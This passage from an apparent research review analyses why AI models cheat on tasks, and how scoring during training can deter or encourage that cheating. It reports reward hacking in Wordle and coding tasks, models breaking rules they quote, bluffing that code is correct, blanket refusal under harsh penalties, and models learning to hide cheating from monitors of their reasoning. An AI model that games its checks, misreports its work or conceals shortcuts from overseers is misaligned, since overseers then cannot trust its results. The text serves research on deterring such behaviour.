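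Repeated cheating is just as hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, a pattern the researchers call addictive. But a calculating agent would also keep cheating, since finding the answer takes much less effort once it knows where to look.

Comparisons between models give less support to the payoff account. If a low chance of honest success were the main cause of cheating, the weakest models should cheat the most. Kouremetis and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how many puzzles a model solved and how often it tried to cheat. They report that AISI also found no clear trend and attributed cheating largely to the details of each model's alignment training. In CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer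 ones but also found fewer of the clues, so weaker models may lack the ability both to cheat and to succeed honestly.

The software an agent runs in can affect how often it cheats as much as the task does. Phan and colleagues ran six agents both in their developers' own software and in a general-purpose program that let them use the same computer tools. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate went from 42% to 97%, although the tasks and their scoring stayed the same. A jump that large looks more like learned behaviour that depends on the setting than a result of the software changing how easily the agent finds shortcuts or solves tasks, although that is also possible.

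The best-supported finding is that instructions reduce cheating. They did so in every experiment that tested them, often by more than half, and usually without changing what a model stood to gain or lose by cheating. This is consistent with models that generally try to do what the user wants but fill gaps in their instructions badly, especially when honest work is failing. That explanation fits less well for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which still cheated in most CheatBench tasks after being explicitly asked not to, and for the models that quoted a rule and then broke it.

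The experiments therefore support the prediction that models cheat more when honest success is unlikely, but give little reason to think that this is because failure has stopped deterring them. Models cheated much less when threatened with automatic failure, even on puzzles where the threat should hardly have mattered. None of these experiments tried a penalty worse than failure, so it is still unknown whether one would deter finished models any better.

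## What training does when a caught cheat scores the same as an honest failure

A threat in a prompt works only if the model reads and believes it. Training scores can change a model's behaviour even if it never learns the scoring rules, because developers score what the model did and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Penalizing a caught cheat more than an honest failure could therefore matter in training even if it made no difference to a finished model.

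### Scoring each attempt against its group

Developers train many models on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers. In the simplest version of this reinforcement learning, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a cheat that the program accepts scores the same as a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the training record can distinguish the two if the record holds only the program's verdicts. An audit provides the outside information developers need to distinguish them, such as the results of hidden tests.

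Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model make a group of several attempts at each task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Some developers omit this step, as do the first calculations below.

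If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. This happens often on hard tasks. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested two small models on two collections of maths problems. Before training, the models failed every attempt on between 42% and 83% of the problems, depending on the model and the collection.

### Eight attempts at a task that is too hard

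Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it cannot solve. Five are honest failures, two are cheats that an audit catches, and one is an undetected cheat that scores 1. The table shows the advantages under three possible scores for a caught cheat.

| Score for a caught cheat | Undetected cheat | Each honest failure | Each caught cheat | Average of the three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.208 |
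| −0.5 | +1.000 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| −1 | +1.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 | −0.208 |

If a caught cheat scores 0, the group's average is 0.125. Training then discourages caught cheats and honest failures equally and strongly encourages the undetected cheat, so cheating becomes more likely overall. If a caught cheat scores −1, the average falls to −0.125. Cheats now score worse on average than honest failures, so cheating becomes less likely overall, although training still encourages the undetected cheat.

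The deterrence formula also gives a break-even score of −0.5. The audits caught two cheats in three, so with c = 1 and q = 0 the gap needed is (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. The formula applies without the model having to calculate anything, because training averages the scores.

With f = 0, better detection cannot make training discourage cheating on this task. If the audits catch all three cheats, all eight attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing. The model changes only when a cheat escapes, and that change always encourages cheating. Catching 99 cheats in 100 only makes this rarer. If a caught cheat scores −1 instead, a group with three caught cheats gives each of them −0.625 and each honest failure +0.375, relative to the group's average.

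A score of 0 does discourage cheating on easy tasks. Suppose that out of eight attempts, six succeed honestly, one cheats and is caught, and one cheats and escapes. The caught cheat gets −0.875 and everything else gets +0.125, so the average cheat gets −0.375. Because models train on a mixture of tasks, honesty learned on easy tasks may carry over to hard ones. Scoring caught cheats 0 could therefore work better than it would if models trained on hard tasks alone, though cheating learned on hard tasks could also spread to easy ones.

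Dividing these advantages by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes. When a caught cheat scores 0, the undetected cheat's advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.47. The division also limits the effect of a harsher penalty. Caught cheats get an advantage of −1.37 if they score −1 and −1.62 if they score −10, and no penalty can push it noticeably lower. As the penalty grows, the advantages of the undetected cheat and the honest failures both approach +0.54, so training barely distinguishes between them. The lexicographic algorithms of Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring violations and task success separately.

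GRPO also applies the same advantage to every part of an attempt, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. Rewarding an honest failure therefore strengthens its mistakes along with its honesty.

### Testing the gap during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared the two ways of scoring a caught cheat in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The ordinary check would run a test function the model supplied, so the model could pass by writing a fake test. The audit ran each problem's real tests. The model had already learned to cheat in about 24% of its attempts. They then trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step.

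A pass scored 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. A caught cheat scored 0.5 in one run and −2.5 in another, which gives gaps of f = 0 and f = 1 on the scale used here. In both runs, the audits covered the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step. Over the last ten steps, the model cheated in 46.37% of its attempts with f = 0 and 0.04% with f = 1. It also solved about 5 percentage points more of the problems correctly with f = 1. Without any audits, it cheated in about 53% of its attempts, so audits with f = 0 reduced cheating only slightly. This is the most direct evidence that the gap matters in training, though it comes from one run per setting.

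The researchers audited every pass in three further pairs of runs. Near the end, the model still cheated in 21%, 1% and 8% of its attempts with f = 0, but it stopped cheating with f = 1. The basic formula doesn't explain why any cheating survived complete detection, since a cheat could no longer gain anything. This may be partly because some attempts contained both a correct solution and a fake test. Those attempts passed the audit and earned the full score, so training reinforced writing fake tests along with correct solutions. With f = 0, as many as 43% of attempts near the end still contained a fake test, compared with at most 0.12% with f = 1.

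A gap of 0.25 also suppressed cheating in the one run that used it. Dividing by the standard deviation helps explain why such a small gap was enough. If a group contains only honest failures and caught cheats, each one's advantage is almost the same with a gap of 0.25 as with a gap of 1, because the division scales up small differences.

When only some passes were audited, which problems were checked mattered as much as the gap. Li and colleagues set f = 1 and audited about a third of all passes. When they started with the problems that had the fewest passes, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When they chose problems at random, the model cheated in 36% to 52% of its attempts near the end. The formula predicts that random audits would often fail to deter cheating, because with d = 1/3, f = 1 and c = 1, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest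 attempt whenever the chance of solving the problem honestly is below a third.

Auditing problems with few passes first is similar to checking trailing agents more closely, since these problems are usually hard for the model. GRPO also gives an undetected cheat the largest advantage on these problems. This approach needed about half as many audits as random checking, partly because there were fewer passes to check once the cheating stopped.

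The number of passes becomes a poor guide to difficulty if cheating spreads. In the runs with f = 0, the model learned to cheat so often that hard problems also had many passes. More than 80% of the cheats were on problems where at least 12 of the 16 attempts passed, and the problems with the fewest passes had no more cheats than randomly chosen problems.

Heavy penalties did not make up for rare audits. When the researchers audited only a tenth of the passes, a gap of 1 failed in both runs. A gap of 4 reduced cheating to 2% for a while, but cheating rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten more training steps.

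On a second task, Li and colleagues audited a random 28% of the passes and made the penalty large enough to compensate for the cheats they missed, much as Becker's policy would. The gap was about 6. The cheating rate fell below 1% when they left out the division by the standard deviation, but was still about 19% when they included it. Even when cheating fell below 1%, the trained models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits and a gap of 1. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of rare, large corrections.

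The sum of advantages also predicted fairly well whether cheating would persist. For each of 39 runs, the researchers took the starting model's attempts at about 1,000 problems and added up the advantages its cheats would receive under that run's audits and penalty. They predicted that cheating would die out if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction was correct in 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The runs were all short and used small models that already cheated, so they don't show whether a gap would stop cheating from emerging.

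### Fines that leave a cheat ahead of an honest failure

The second task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

Some models learned to cheat from examples. The researchers collected about 15,600 passing solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, only 1.2% of which were cheats it used when it could not find an answer. After imitating these solutions and then training on pass-or-fail scores, Qwen2.5-7B cheated more than 96% of the time in its final evaluation.

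Khalifa and colleagues then subtracted a flat fine of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the score of every cheat. The scoring program detected every cheat because it had access to the true answer. An undetected cheat would have scored 1, so a fined cheat still scored 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. An honest failure scored 0, so the penalty gap was negative even with the largest fine.

Every penalty still brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further, while the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to two sets of programming problems that the model had not trained on. As the penalty increased, cheats went from 38% of passing solutions to 15% on one set, HumanEval, and from 14% to 3% on the other, LeetCodeDataset.

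The likely reason is that the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, it eventually solved about 78% of them honestly. At that success rate, honest attempts score far more on average than the 0.25 a cheat gets. But on a puzzle the model can't solve, a cheat still scores more than an honest failure. In a group with seven honest failures and one fined cheat, the cheat gets an advantage of +0.22 at the largest fine. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 2.47, the same as without a fine. Measuring cheating separately on easy and hard puzzles would show whether the remaining cheats came from puzzles the model couldn't solve.

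Developers can rarely detect cheating this well. If they knew the true answer to every task, they could reward correct answers and give cheats nothing. Khalifa and colleagues note that their method doesn't strictly need the answers, because every cheat in this task changes a file in a way that a simple comparison would reveal. Many other kinds of cheating leave no such trace.

Adding warnings against cheating to the training prompts suppressed cheating faster than the fines did, but it also made the model worse at solving puzzles honestly. Under the strictest warning, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

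### Claims that no checker can catch

Some false claims can escape every check. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that it has none. A model that reviews programs can therefore call a buggy one correct without much risk. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how training rewards affect this kind of bluffing.

In the code task, the model is given a short Python function, which is buggy half the time. If it answers "correct", it gets a fixed reward, b, whether or not the function is buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the function fail, and it gets a reward, r, if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. Let p be the share of these attempts that succeed when the function is buggy. On a buggy function, bluffing with "correct" earns b for certain, while honestly answering "buggy" earns pr on average.

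GRPO turns this difference directly into a push. If k of the n attempts in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of each bluff is

((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)

This is positive when b is more than pr, so honesty should survive only if pr is more than b. For example, if b is 0.6 and the model succeeds in 77% of its attempts, r has to be more than about 0.78.

Most of the experiments used a logic task where the model decided whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. An unproved claim that it did earned a reward of b. When the statement did not follow, the honest answer was to say so, and the model had to list everything that did follow to earn r. In a control, the honest answer earned rewards at random, with the same average as at the start of training, so the model could not earn more by getting better at it. The table shows how often the model gave the honest answer at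 the end of training on the easier of two versions of the task.

| pr/b at the start | Honest answers, checked payment | Honest answers, random payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | Not run |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% | 0% to 1% |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Before this training, the model was honest about 99% of the time. At a ratio of 0.80, honest answers fell to 2% or less within 40 steps. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could still separate true claims from false ones in the models whose honesty had collapsed. These models still had the information needed to answer honestly but had stopped using it.

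The threshold also held across seven combinations of models and tasks. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as 20% honest answers or fewer.

The "race" in the title is between the model's improvement at the task and the loss of its honest attempts. In the four runs with a checked payment and a ratio of 0.95, honest answers fell sharply, to 6% in one case, and then recovered. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07 before honest attempts died out. The random payment did not help the model improve in this way, and all nine random-payment runs below the threshold collapsed, across both versions of the logic task.

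Rewarding honesty far more caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models found more of the bugs but recognised correct programs only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well on correct programs as before training. The updates from buggy programs at the higher ratio had also affected how the models judged correct ones, so a model can learn a general preference for an answer along with the ability to justify it.

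Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting with a generous reward and reducing it after the model has improved. On the harder logic task, they first rewarded only answers with valid proof, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward at which the original model's ratio was 0.92 and the improved model's was 1.07. In three runs, the improved model's share of honest answers never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. The original model's share, when it was trained at that reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

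Nobody catches the bluff in these experiments, so d, the share of bluffs caught, is 0 and no penalty could have any effect. The researchers could only change the reward for honest success relative to bluffing, and an honest attempt that failed still got nothing. If extra tests caught a share d of the bluffs and scored them 0, like a failed attempt, the threshold for pr/b would fall from 1 to 1 − d, ignoring any spillover from other programs. With 30% detection, honesty would survive at ratios above 0.7. But if the bug were too subtle for the model to find, p would be close to zero, and bluffing would still score higher on average unless a caught bluff scored less than a failed attempt.

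### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

If a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing can't lower the score. Guessing isn't necessarily dishonest, but the scoring treats it like cheating in this section's title: "I don't know" corresponds to an honest failure, a wrong guess corresponds to a caught cheat, and both score 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this argument about guessing by language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As Bottman and Oblomkov summarise it, right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and a penalty for errors determines how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile.

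Suppose a right answer scores 1, admitting ignorance scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, so that λ is the penalty gap. A model with a chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p)λ on average if it answers. It should therefore answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1, 75% when λ = 3 and 90% when λ = 9. The American SAT used to take off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This set the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess gained nothing on average, and guessing helped only students who could rule out an option.

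Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school maths problems under this kind of scoring. It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so their rule predicted that it would keep answering up to a penalty of about 2.3. It still answered at a penalty of about 3, perhaps because it improved during training. At a penalty of about 9, it almost stopped answering. An ideal student would still have answered the easy questions, but this model learned to claim ignorance on easy and hard questions alike. They report that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) also found that a harsh penalty taught a model to abstain from everything, while under a milder penalty the excess caution was temporary.

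The opposite failure occurs when training gives no credit for abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline maths problems that had no answer. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on them restored that willingness. This made an honest refusal score higher than a made-up answer, but developers had to know which problems were impossible.

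### Training a model to cheat silently

The group of eight also shows the main danger of penalizing cheats. Lowering a caught cheat's score from 0 to −1 raises the undetected cheat's advantage from 0.875 to 1.125, because the penalties pull down the group's average. The gap between escaping and getting caught doubles, from 1 to 2. This is Sanchirico's point about sanctions and concealment, but here the cheat doesn't need to want to hide, because training strengthens any consistent difference that separates undetected cheats from caught ones.

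A model's written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this. Many models write it out before they answer, and some write that they are taking a shortcut. If developers penalize the shortcuts they find in it, the model can improve its score by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which the scores put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

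If those features track the number of cheats, silent cheating roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning is the most likely cause of the silence. An earlier study by Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, also found that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

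A penalty can look large enough on average and still have this effect. Suppose a model that cannot solve a task honestly cheats openly half the time and silently the other half, and that undetected cheats pass. Audits catch 90% of the open cheats and 30% of the silent ones, or 60% overall. This is above the 50% that the formula requires when f = 1, so the penalty seems sufficient. But an open cheat scores −0.8 on average and a silent one +0.4, against 0 for an honest failure. Training would therefore reduce open cheating and increase silent cheating, and the overall detection rate would fall towards 30%. Deterring the silent cheats would require an f of more than 2.3.

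Developers can reduce this risk by basing penalties on evidence that is hard to fake, such as hidden tests or a record of changed files, and by keeping the model's written reasoning out of the score. They can still read the reasoning to find cheats that these checks missed. Li and colleagues used real tests in this way in their experiments and treated them as reliable. They warn that training would push the model towards any blind spots in such tests.
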